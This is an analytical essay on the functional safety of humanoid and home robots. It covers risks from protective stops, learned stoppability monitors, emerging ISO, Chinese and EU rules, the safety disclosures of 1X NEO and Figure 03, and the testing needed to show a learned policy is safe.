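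The team also tested communication failures by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting the wired link and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall. By contrast, Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that communication problems with an external safety controller would make an earlier version of the company's humanoid Digit fall.

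Twelve successes are encouraging but prove little about rare falls. If the robot had a 22% chance of falling at each stop, it would still complete twelve stops without a fall 5% of the time. The study's plan also included 20 to 30 trials for each of several other situations, such as a person breaking the curtain while the robot walks or picks up a cube, but the study reports outcomes only for communication loss. It leaves the rate of false stops, the robot's availability and the relation between speed and stopping distance to a follow-up study.

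Siemens claims no PL or SIL for the complete system. The team tentatively compares the halt to a category 1 stop, though category 2 seems closer because the motors stay powered to hold the robot up. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's newer emergency stop removes power once the robot has stopped. Removing power is safe only if the robot's final pose is stable without it.

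### Adding the harm that stops cause

The basic model has no term for injuries caused by stopping. Their rate is

a × P(harm given a stop),

which adds to the rate of demands that the function fails to meet and the rate of dangers it does not cover. Falls that happen without any stop belong with the uncovered dangers.

Suppose a humanoid stops four times an hour around the clock, like the example arm. If, for illustration, one stop in 1,000 ends in a fall and one such fall in ten injures somebody, P(harm given a stop) is 10⁻⁴. Stops would then cause about 3.5 injuries a year, roughly 1,300 times the 0.0026 a year from hidden hardware failures. The two causes would contribute equally if only one stop in 13 million injured somebody.

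This term uses the rate of all activations, *a*, rather than the rate of true demands, *d*, so unnecessary stops count in full. If 49 of every 50 stops are unnecessary, they cause 3.4 of the 3.5 injuries. Dust on a scanner or a lost wireless message can therefore lead to injuries by triggering an unnecessary stop. Functional tests that stop the robot also add risk. Eight such tests an hour, the rate that the 100-to-1 rule required for the example arm's true demands, would add 7 injuries a year.

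Measuring P(harm given a stop) in an empty test hall would not be enough, because a separation monitor stops the robot when somebody is close. A fall after such a stop is therefore more likely to hit a person than a fall at a random moment. Multiplying the chance of a fall by the average share of time that people are nearby would underestimate the danger.

In this example, the stops still prevent about 700 injuries a year and cause 3.5, so switching the function off would be far worse. A wider protective zone around this humanoid would trigger extra stops, which make people safer only if more than one in 10,000 of them prevents an injury of similar severity. Beyond some distance, widening the zone would cause more harm than it prevents.

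The Siemens study lists limiting the demand rate as an interim measure. It also recommends physical protection against falls and keeping the walking speed within the range from which the balance controller can recover. At a 10⁻⁴ chance of harm per stop, a target of one injury in 100 years would allow 100 stops a year, or about two a week instead of 96 a day.

An engineer could relax the limit by showing that falls are rarer. About 3,000 stops without a fall would support a claim of less than one fall per 1,000 stops at 95% confidence. A robot making four stops an hour around the clock could complete them in about a month. The tests would need to cover the loads, floors and phases of the stride that occur in normal work.

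### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Whether a stop succeeds depends partly on what the robot is doing when the stop begins. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would succeed. Their G1 humanoid picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. A separate fallback policy handled the stop by bringing the robot to a standing pose with both feet on the ground and its arms in a default position.

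For a robot in state *x*, meaning its current pose and motion, they define

V(x) is the probability that the robot, if it begins the stop in state x, reaches the standing pose in time without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation.

A state is stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold. To find V(x), the team recorded states during the task, loaded them into a simulator, triggered the fallback policy from each one and labelled the result a success or a failure. They used a simulator because finding V(x) on a real robot would mean triggering thousands of stops, some of which would damage it.

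They first trained the monitor on three recorded runs of the task. In each of 17 further rounds, they added three runs and sampled most densely where the monitor had been making mistakes. The final version, trained on 7,339 labelled states from 54 runs, correctly classified 87.9% of unstoppable states and 94.3% of stoppable ones. A monitor trained on 12,564 evenly sampled states from 54 runs did about as well, with 89.2% and 94.8%, so the method's main benefit was needing about 40% fewer labelled states.

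Stops failed in 28 to 29% of states in the evenly sampled simulation data, and in about 35% of states in data recorded on the real robot. At four stops an hour, a robot stopped at random moments would average more than one failed stop an hour. Most of these failures were not falls. Typically, the robot stood still but its upper body hit something while moving to the default pose, because the fallback policy had no information about the surroundings. The percentages therefore can't be used as P(harm given a stop). A fallback policy that avoided the conveyor might prevent many of the failures.

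A monitor can reduce the risk by stopping the robot before it enters an unstoppable state. With the simulated figures, 27% of all sampled states are unstoppable, compared with about 4.6% of the states the monitor approved, so about one stop in 22 would still fail. The early stops also raise *a*, so the injury rate falls only if the chance of harm drops by a larger factor than the number of stops rises.

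Shifting the monitor's decision threshold makes it stricter, at the cost of more false alarms:

| Setting, in simulation | Unstoppable states recognized | Stoppable states wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| Intermediate | 94.1% | 6.4% |
| Most lenient | 81.5% | 1.1% |

On five new runs recorded on the real robot, the monitor correctly flagged 94.1% of unstoppable states but also flagged 30% of stoppable ones. If 35% of the states were unstoppable, it would flag just over half of all states, and a robot that stopped at each warning would make little progress on its task. Sun and colleagues leave the monitor's connection to the robot's switching logic for future work, so the study does not show how often the monitor would interrupt the task.

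A different floor could also make the monitor less reliable. When the team increased friction in the simulator, the share of unstoppable states rose from 30.5% to 36.8%, and the monitor detected only 74.7% of them, down from 88.8%. The unstoppable states it missed rose from 3.4% to 9.3% of all states. With more grip, the abrupt stop tipped the robot over the edges of its feet, a kind of failure the monitor had not learned to predict.

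Sun and colleagues argue that recognizing over 99% of unstoppable states meets the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. A miss rate of 0.6% falls numerically within the SIL 2 band for probability of failure on demand (PFD), but it measures prediction accuracy, not availability, and PFD is the wrong measure at high demand rates. If the robot approached an unstoppable state once a minute and the monitor missed 0.6% of these states, it would miss about nine a day, whereas a SIL 2 function in high-demand mode must average less than one dangerous failure in 114 years.

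Three Siemens researchers worked on both studies. The later study concludes, more cautiously, that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but cannot by itself support a certifiable PFH.

### ISO 25785-1 and interim rules

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". These robots need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels. According to the proposal for the standard, which the British trade association MTA reproduces, existing standards are not enough. The standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, does not cover industrial workplaces.

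By June 2026, ISO had started consultation on a committee draft (stage 30.20), which still has to pass wider votes. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which points to publication around mid-2028. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* reported in September 2026 that no publication date had been announced.

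The published scope does not specify whether the standard will set a PFH for the balance controller or a maximum chance of falling per stop. The scope covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It excludes robots that a person steers continuously and the hazards of dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal, which a falling robot could spill on people nearby. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 will cover its integration into a workplace.

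Europe's new machinery regulation will apply well before that timeline ends. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. Until that project produces a recognized standard, manufacturers will have to justify a walking robot's stop in some other way. Some are already preparing to sell such robots. In September 2026, Agility unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

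China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a 北京日报 interview with one of the drafters. A robot at that speed would travel at most 0.55 metres in the 1.1 seconds that the Siemens team allowed for a stop. The balance controller also has less energy to absorb when the robot is moving more slowly.

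The other requirements the drafter describes concern performance, such as updating the robot's measured body state at least 200 times a second. They help a robot keep its balance but set no limit on how often it may fall. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that China's industry ministry is seeking comments from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety.

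## Home and service robots without an independent safety function

The humanoid in the Siemens cell relied on an unrated computer to stop, but certified devices detected the person and sent the stop command. A home robot may have no certified protection. If its learned policy makes a dangerous mistake, people's safety then depends on how heavy, fast, strong and hard the robot is.

Without a separate safety function, nothing responds to a demand, so the PFD is 1. The formula with coverage becomes

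h = Σ sᵢ[(1 − cᵢ) + cᵢ × 1] = Σ sᵢ.

Without an independent safety function, the hazard frequency equals the rate of dangerous situations. If the example arm lost its separation monitor, all of its roughly 701 dangerous situations a year would become hazards, instead of about seven. At one injury per 20 hazards, the arm would cause about 35 injuries a year.

The cap h ≤ λ doesn't apply to a robot without an independent safety function, just as it doesn't apply to dangers outside a safety function's coverage. Treating the policy as permanently failed doesn't help either, because there is no independent safety function to limit the risk. In IEC 61508 terms, the policy itself acts as the safety function in continuous mode, and its rate of dangerous errors is its PFH.

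An engineer can still reduce either of two factors:

injuries per hour = s × P(injury given a dangerous situation).

The policy largely determines the first. The robot's hardware can limit the second.

### Why the usual protection does not fit a home

A factory can fence off a robot, train everyone who goes near it and give it a fixed list of tasks. An integrator assesses the cell before work starts, and technicians return for proof tests. A home robot shares rooms with the people it serves, its owner can ask for a new task at any time, and no technician visits each year to test the hardware.

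The people around the robot differ too. According to a working draft from ISO on requirements common to all robots, service robots can be used "with any age or ability". The Robot Report contrasts trained warehouse staff with a household that has children and pets. A toddler's head is at about the height of an adult-sized robot's hands. A frail or sleeping person may not move out of the way, and a dog may run between the robot's legs.

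Home robots also have to make contact with people as part of their work. The example arm's minimum separation was 1.1 metres before margins, which is about the width of a kitchen aisle. A monitor that enforced this distance would stop a home robot whenever somebody came to the sink, and would prevent it from handing anyone a cup. Makers also can't assume that rooms will be empty. The robotics company 1X, for example, advertises a humanoid that does chores while its owner relaxes or works nearby (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*).

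### The case for a robot that is safe by construction

Makers of home robots have a good argument for relying on the robot's body for safety instead of a certified stop. A robot too light and soft to hurt anyone doesn't need a sensor to recognize a toddler. The protection its body provides has no hidden electronic failures for a proof test to find, and an impatient owner can't bypass it. It covers any command a policy could issue, including one from a bad update. This approach also fits ISO 12100, which puts removing hazards before guarding against them.

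A robot vacuum cleaner that weighs 4 kilograms and moves at 0.3 metres per second, for example, has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy. It can bump into feet repeatedly without injuring anyone, however badly it navigates.

1X makes the same argument for a much larger robot. The specification in 1X's *NEO* lists its height as 5 feet 6 inches (1.68 metres) and its weight as 66 pounds (30 kilograms). A soft polymer structure wraps the hardware, joint covers leave no pinch points, and tendons move the limbs with little inertia.

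The tendon drive matters because it uses low gear ratios, and a motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the ratio. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) gives ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1 for the hands, compared with 100:1 or 200:1 in many robot hands. At 10:1, a motor adds a hundredth of the inertia it would add at 100:1. The fingers also yield when pushed, and the motors can sense the push.

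The makers' other two measures concern the robot's decisions. For chores that NEO doesn't know, a 1X employee can supervise it remotely at scheduled times. Better training should also reduce mistakes. Physical Intelligence found that its π0.5 policy succeeded in 83% of familiar tasks when trained with data from robots in many other homes, and in 57% without those data. According to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure reported a larger gain from its dataset of human behavior. The robots completed 56% of household trials in unfamiliar homes with a model trained on that dataset, and 9% with one trained without it.

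### Which measures limit harm whatever the policy does

A physical limit on the robot still holds after retraining, but a lower error rate has to be shown again for each version of the policy.

| Measure | What it changes | Does it hold for any policy? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mass | Energy of a collision at a given speed | Yes | Speed, carried loads |
| Soft cover | Peak force and pressure on the body | Yes | Objects in the hand |
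| Motors too weak to exceed a safe force | Force of a push or squeeze | Yes | The robot can't lift much |
| Force or speed limit in software | Force or speed | Only while the software works | No stated failure rate, unless certified |
| Remote supervisor | Number of errors that continue | No | Unsupervised hours, fast motion |
| More training | Number of errors | No | Unfamiliar situations, updates |

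The software limit keeps the motor's current low only while the controller works, though it is easy to mistake for a physical limit. If the controller fails, a motor strong enough to crush a finger could do so. Certifying the limit to a stated level would make it a safety function.

NEO's published figures show how hard it is to physically limit the harm a useful robot can cause. The ISO 10218 criteria for Class I industrial robots do not apply in homes, but NEO can be compared with the robots they describe, whose hardware is weak enough to justify less demanding safety functions.

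| | Class I limit | 1X's figures for NEO |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 10 kg moving mass | 30 kg for the whole robot |
| Speed | 0.25 m/s | 8.0 m/s for the hands, 6.2 m/s running |
| Force | 50 N | Up to 45 N at a fingertip, but it can lift 70 kg, which takes about 690 N |

Speed makes the largest difference. At 8 metres per second, a hand has about 1,000 times the energy it has at the Class I limit. If the hand strikes with an effective mass of 1 kilogram and its padding compresses by 20 millimetres, the average force (energy divided by that distance) is 25 newtons at 1 metre per second and 1,600 newtons at 8. Padding that makes the slower blow harmless could therefore leave the faster one dangerous.

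Fortune (2026) reports that NEO moves slowly in practice, and ordinary chores don't require a hand speed of 8 metres per second. But if the policy or unrated software keeps it slow, an engineer can't use the lower speed as a physical limit.

Fortune also reports that NEO sometimes falls over. NEO weighs 30 kilograms and its center of mass is about 0.84 metres up, so a fall from standing releases around 250 joules, 12 times as much as the 2-kilogram part dropped from one metre in the earlier example. The floor and the robot's own legs would absorb some of that energy. If NEO were carrying its maximum load of 25 kilograms, the fall would release more.

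A robot with soft hands can still injure people with the objects it holds. 1X shows NEO's hands pouring tea from a kettle, using a screwdriver and picking up a wine glass. If a robot spilled boiling water on a child, its soft hands would not make the scald less severe.

A remote supervisor can help with slow mistakes, such as setting a pan too close to the edge of a table, but may react too late to fast ones. A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre during a one-second reaction time, and the network adds further delay. If supervisors watched 10% of a robot's working hours and prevented half of the dangerous situations in that time, they would remove 5% of the total. Hours under remote control are not evidence of how safely the policy works alone, because a human operator replaces it. This applies to one newspaper reporter's test of NEO, in which a 1X employee operated the robot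 and, according to Fortune, it performed none of the tasks autonomously.

### What 1X and Figure disclose

1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025 at $20,000 and planned the first US deliveries for 2026. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described the robot as upcoming on 3 November 2026, though 1X's chief executive had promised to get it into homes that year. The first robots will be partly remote-controlled, according to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*. 1X wants NEO to eventually assist elderly and disabled people but says it is still refining those uses.

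Figure's home robot, Figure 03, is in trials and not yet on sale to consumers. Figure says it has foam at pinch points, soft textiles over the body and 9% less mass than its predecessor, Figure 02.

| | 1X NEO | Figure 03 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical protection described | Soft body, covered joints, low-inertia drives | Foam at pinch points, soft textiles, lower mass |
| Injury measure given | Head injury criterion below 250 | None |
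| Safety certificate named | None | UN38.3, for the battery |
| Level (PL or SIL) for a stop, speed limit or force limit | None in the specification | None in the launch description |

Either robot could have protective functions that its maker hasn't described publicly, but an outsider can't assign a PFH to an undescribed function. 1X's description of NEO as the "safest" humanoid doesn't include a PFH.

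The head injury criterion (HIC) is 1X's most useful safety figure. It comes from car crash testing and combines the strength and duration of a blow to the head. For a steady acceleration,

HIC = duration in seconds × (acceleration in g)^2.5.

A head acceleration of 49 g for 15 milliseconds gives a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) of 250. The US crash-test standard, FMVSS 208, allows 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for a dummy of a one-year-old, so a value below 250 is encouraging even for a small child. NEO's specification doesn't state which part of the robot struck the test head, or how fast. A hand moving at 1 metre per second, a hand moving at 8 and a falling robot would be different tests. HIC also measures only acceleration, so it would be close to zero if the robot slowly pressed a child's head against a wall, however hard it pressed.

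1X's videos show the hand's fingers yielding when somebody slaps them, hits them with a hammer or closes a drawer on them. This demonstrates only that the hand can absorb a blow. A collision with a person could differ because the hand may have a moving arm behind it.

Figure's public evidence is more specific for the battery than for motion. In addition to UN38.3, a set of tests for transporting lithium batteries safely, Figure requires in *F.03 Battery Development* that the battery emit no flames if a single cell fails catastrophically. To test this, the company heated a cell until it failed. An equivalent for motion would be to limit the injury the robot could cause if its policy issued the worst possible command, and then to test the robot with that command.

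Such a test would have to cover the whole body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a learned policy that takes input from all the robot's sensors and controls every joint in its legs, torso, head, arms and hands. A single wrong output could therefore affect both how hard the robot pushes and whether it stays upright.

In the September 2026 home trials, robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). This success rate doesn't measure safety, because it would count a half-folded towel and knocked-over furniture alike as failures, and a successful trial might have included a dangerous moment. No outside group has tested Figure's home demonstrations.

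### The lawsuit by Figure's former safety head

Robert Gruendel, formerly Figure's head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He alleges that Figure wrongfully fired him after he warned executives that its robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025). Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports the claim that Figure fired him in September, days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints".

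The complaint alleges that Figure 02 produced more than enough force in testing to fracture a skull, according to Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. It also alleges that a malfunctioning robot left a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door, according to Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing*. Gruendel alleges that Figure showed prospective investors a detailed safety roadmap and weakened it after a major funding round. He is seeking damages and a jury trial.

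Figure's spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit the allegations in court. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that no trial had tested any of the claims by early December 2026. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, says the company will sell to consumers only after it has proved safety and reliability.

The court may decide why Figure dismissed Gruendel without settling how dangerous the robots are. If the allegations about force are accurate, Figure 02's hardware did not limit harm to a survivable level, and safety depended on the robot rarely making violent movements. The allegations don't show that the same is true of Figure 03. The newer robot is 9% lighter, but Figure says its actuators can move twice as fast. A limb that was 9% lighter and moved twice as fast would have 3.6 times the kinetic energy. Figure could address this part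 of the dispute by publishing impact measurements for the new robot at full speed.

### What the standards and the law require

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots in homes and other non-industrial settings. The 2014 edition, which covers personal care robots, requires designers to assess hazards and sets performance levels for functions such as protective stops, speed control, force control and stability, depending on the type of robot. A maker that followed it would have to state what level its stop or force limit achieves, unless the risk assessment showed that the robot didn't need that function.

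ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a second edition, was in final approval in June 2026. It extends the scope to service robots for both personal and commercial use. The draft bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between robots and people, and it adds information on functional safety. Makers should check the published edition for force limits and performance levels before designing to the draft.

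In North America, UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It deals with fire, electric shock and injury from moving parts, which is much more than a battery certificate covers. UL's standards generally call for a functional safety evaluation where protection depends on electronics or software. US federal law doesn't require a maker to get safety approval before selling a home robot, so certification to UL 3300 is mostly a commercial decision.

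European law is more demanding. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets binding requirements for machinery:

- A control system with self-evolving behavior must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- A remote connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. This would affect NEO, which owners can control from anywhere through an app and a headset.
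- An outside body must assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behavior that ensure safety functions.

The last requirement creates a dilemma for a maker that relies on a well-trained policy. If the maker argues that the policy keeps people safe, the policy arguably ensures a safety function and needs an outside assessment, though the maker might still argue that a policy whose weights stay fixed between updates is not "self-evolving". If the maker denies that the policy keeps people safe, it has to show that something else does.

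It is also unclear whether the regulation covers every home robot. It exempts household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules, and a maker could try to classify a chore robot as an appliance. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, links the draft of ISO 13482 to both the old machinery directive and the new regulation, which suggests that standards bodies treat service robots as machinery. 1X plans to sell NEO outside the United States from 2027, and would need to know whether the regulation covers it before entering the European market.

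### How safe the policy would have to be on its own

Suppose a maker wants no more than one injury a year that needs medical treatment for every 1,000 robots. Each robot works near people for 1,000 hours a year, a little under three hours a day. The target is then 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. If one in 20 dangerous situations injures somebody that badly, the policy may create at most

10⁻⁶ / 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous situations per hour.

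That limit allows one dangerous situation in 50 years of use. The example arm's policy creates 0.08 an hour, 4,000 times the limit. Figure's human-behavior data roughly halved the share of failed trials, from 91% to 44%. If each comparable advance halved the rate of dangerous situations, it would take 12 such advances to reach the limit.

A rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, treated as a PFH, is still too high for SIL 1. A target ten times stricter would put the policy in the SIL 1 band, but the maker would need test evidence that the policy meets the lower rate.

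By the 3/t rule, showing that a robot meets the original target requires 150,000 hours of testing without a dangerous situation. In 30 test homes, that means 5,000 hours in each, or about seven months of continuous testing. Adcock (2026) posted four hours of footage from Figure's 30 homes. Even if it showed no dangerous situation, the footage would only establish that the rate is probably below 0.75 per hour, a limit 37,500 times the target.

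A less harmful body would reduce the testing considerably:

| Share of dangerous situations that injure someone | Highest permitted rate per hour | Test hours with no dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 150,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1,500 |

The maker would also have to prove the lower share, but much of the evidence can come from crash-test dummies. If the robot strikes a dummy at the highest speed and force its hardware allows, the result stays valid when the policy changes. The test would have to include a fall and the objects the robot is likely to carry.

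Even an imperfect separate safety function could have a similar effect. If it prevented 90% of dangerous situations, the policy could create ten times as many and still meet the target, as long as the function rarely failed and its stops were harmless. A certified limit on the robot's hand speed might be a practical start, because it doesn't need to recognize people and would still let the robot touch them.

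Without either, each update puts the whole argument in doubt. 1X says NEO will gain abilities with every software update. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 1,000 hours a year, needs 55 days to accumulate 150,000 hours with one version, so monthly updates would not leave enough time. The test would also expose customers to the risk. In a fleet of 10,000 robots that barely met the target, a bad update that made dangerous situations ten times as frequent would raise injuries from one every five weeks to about two a week.

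The maker might not notice the change before somebody was hurt. A robot without a safety function keeps no log of protective stops, so the maker learns of near misses only by looking for them in video or from owners' reports. Figure 03 can upload large amounts of data for training, and Figure could use software to search those recordings for near misses. Owners would have to let the company analyze video from inside their homes.
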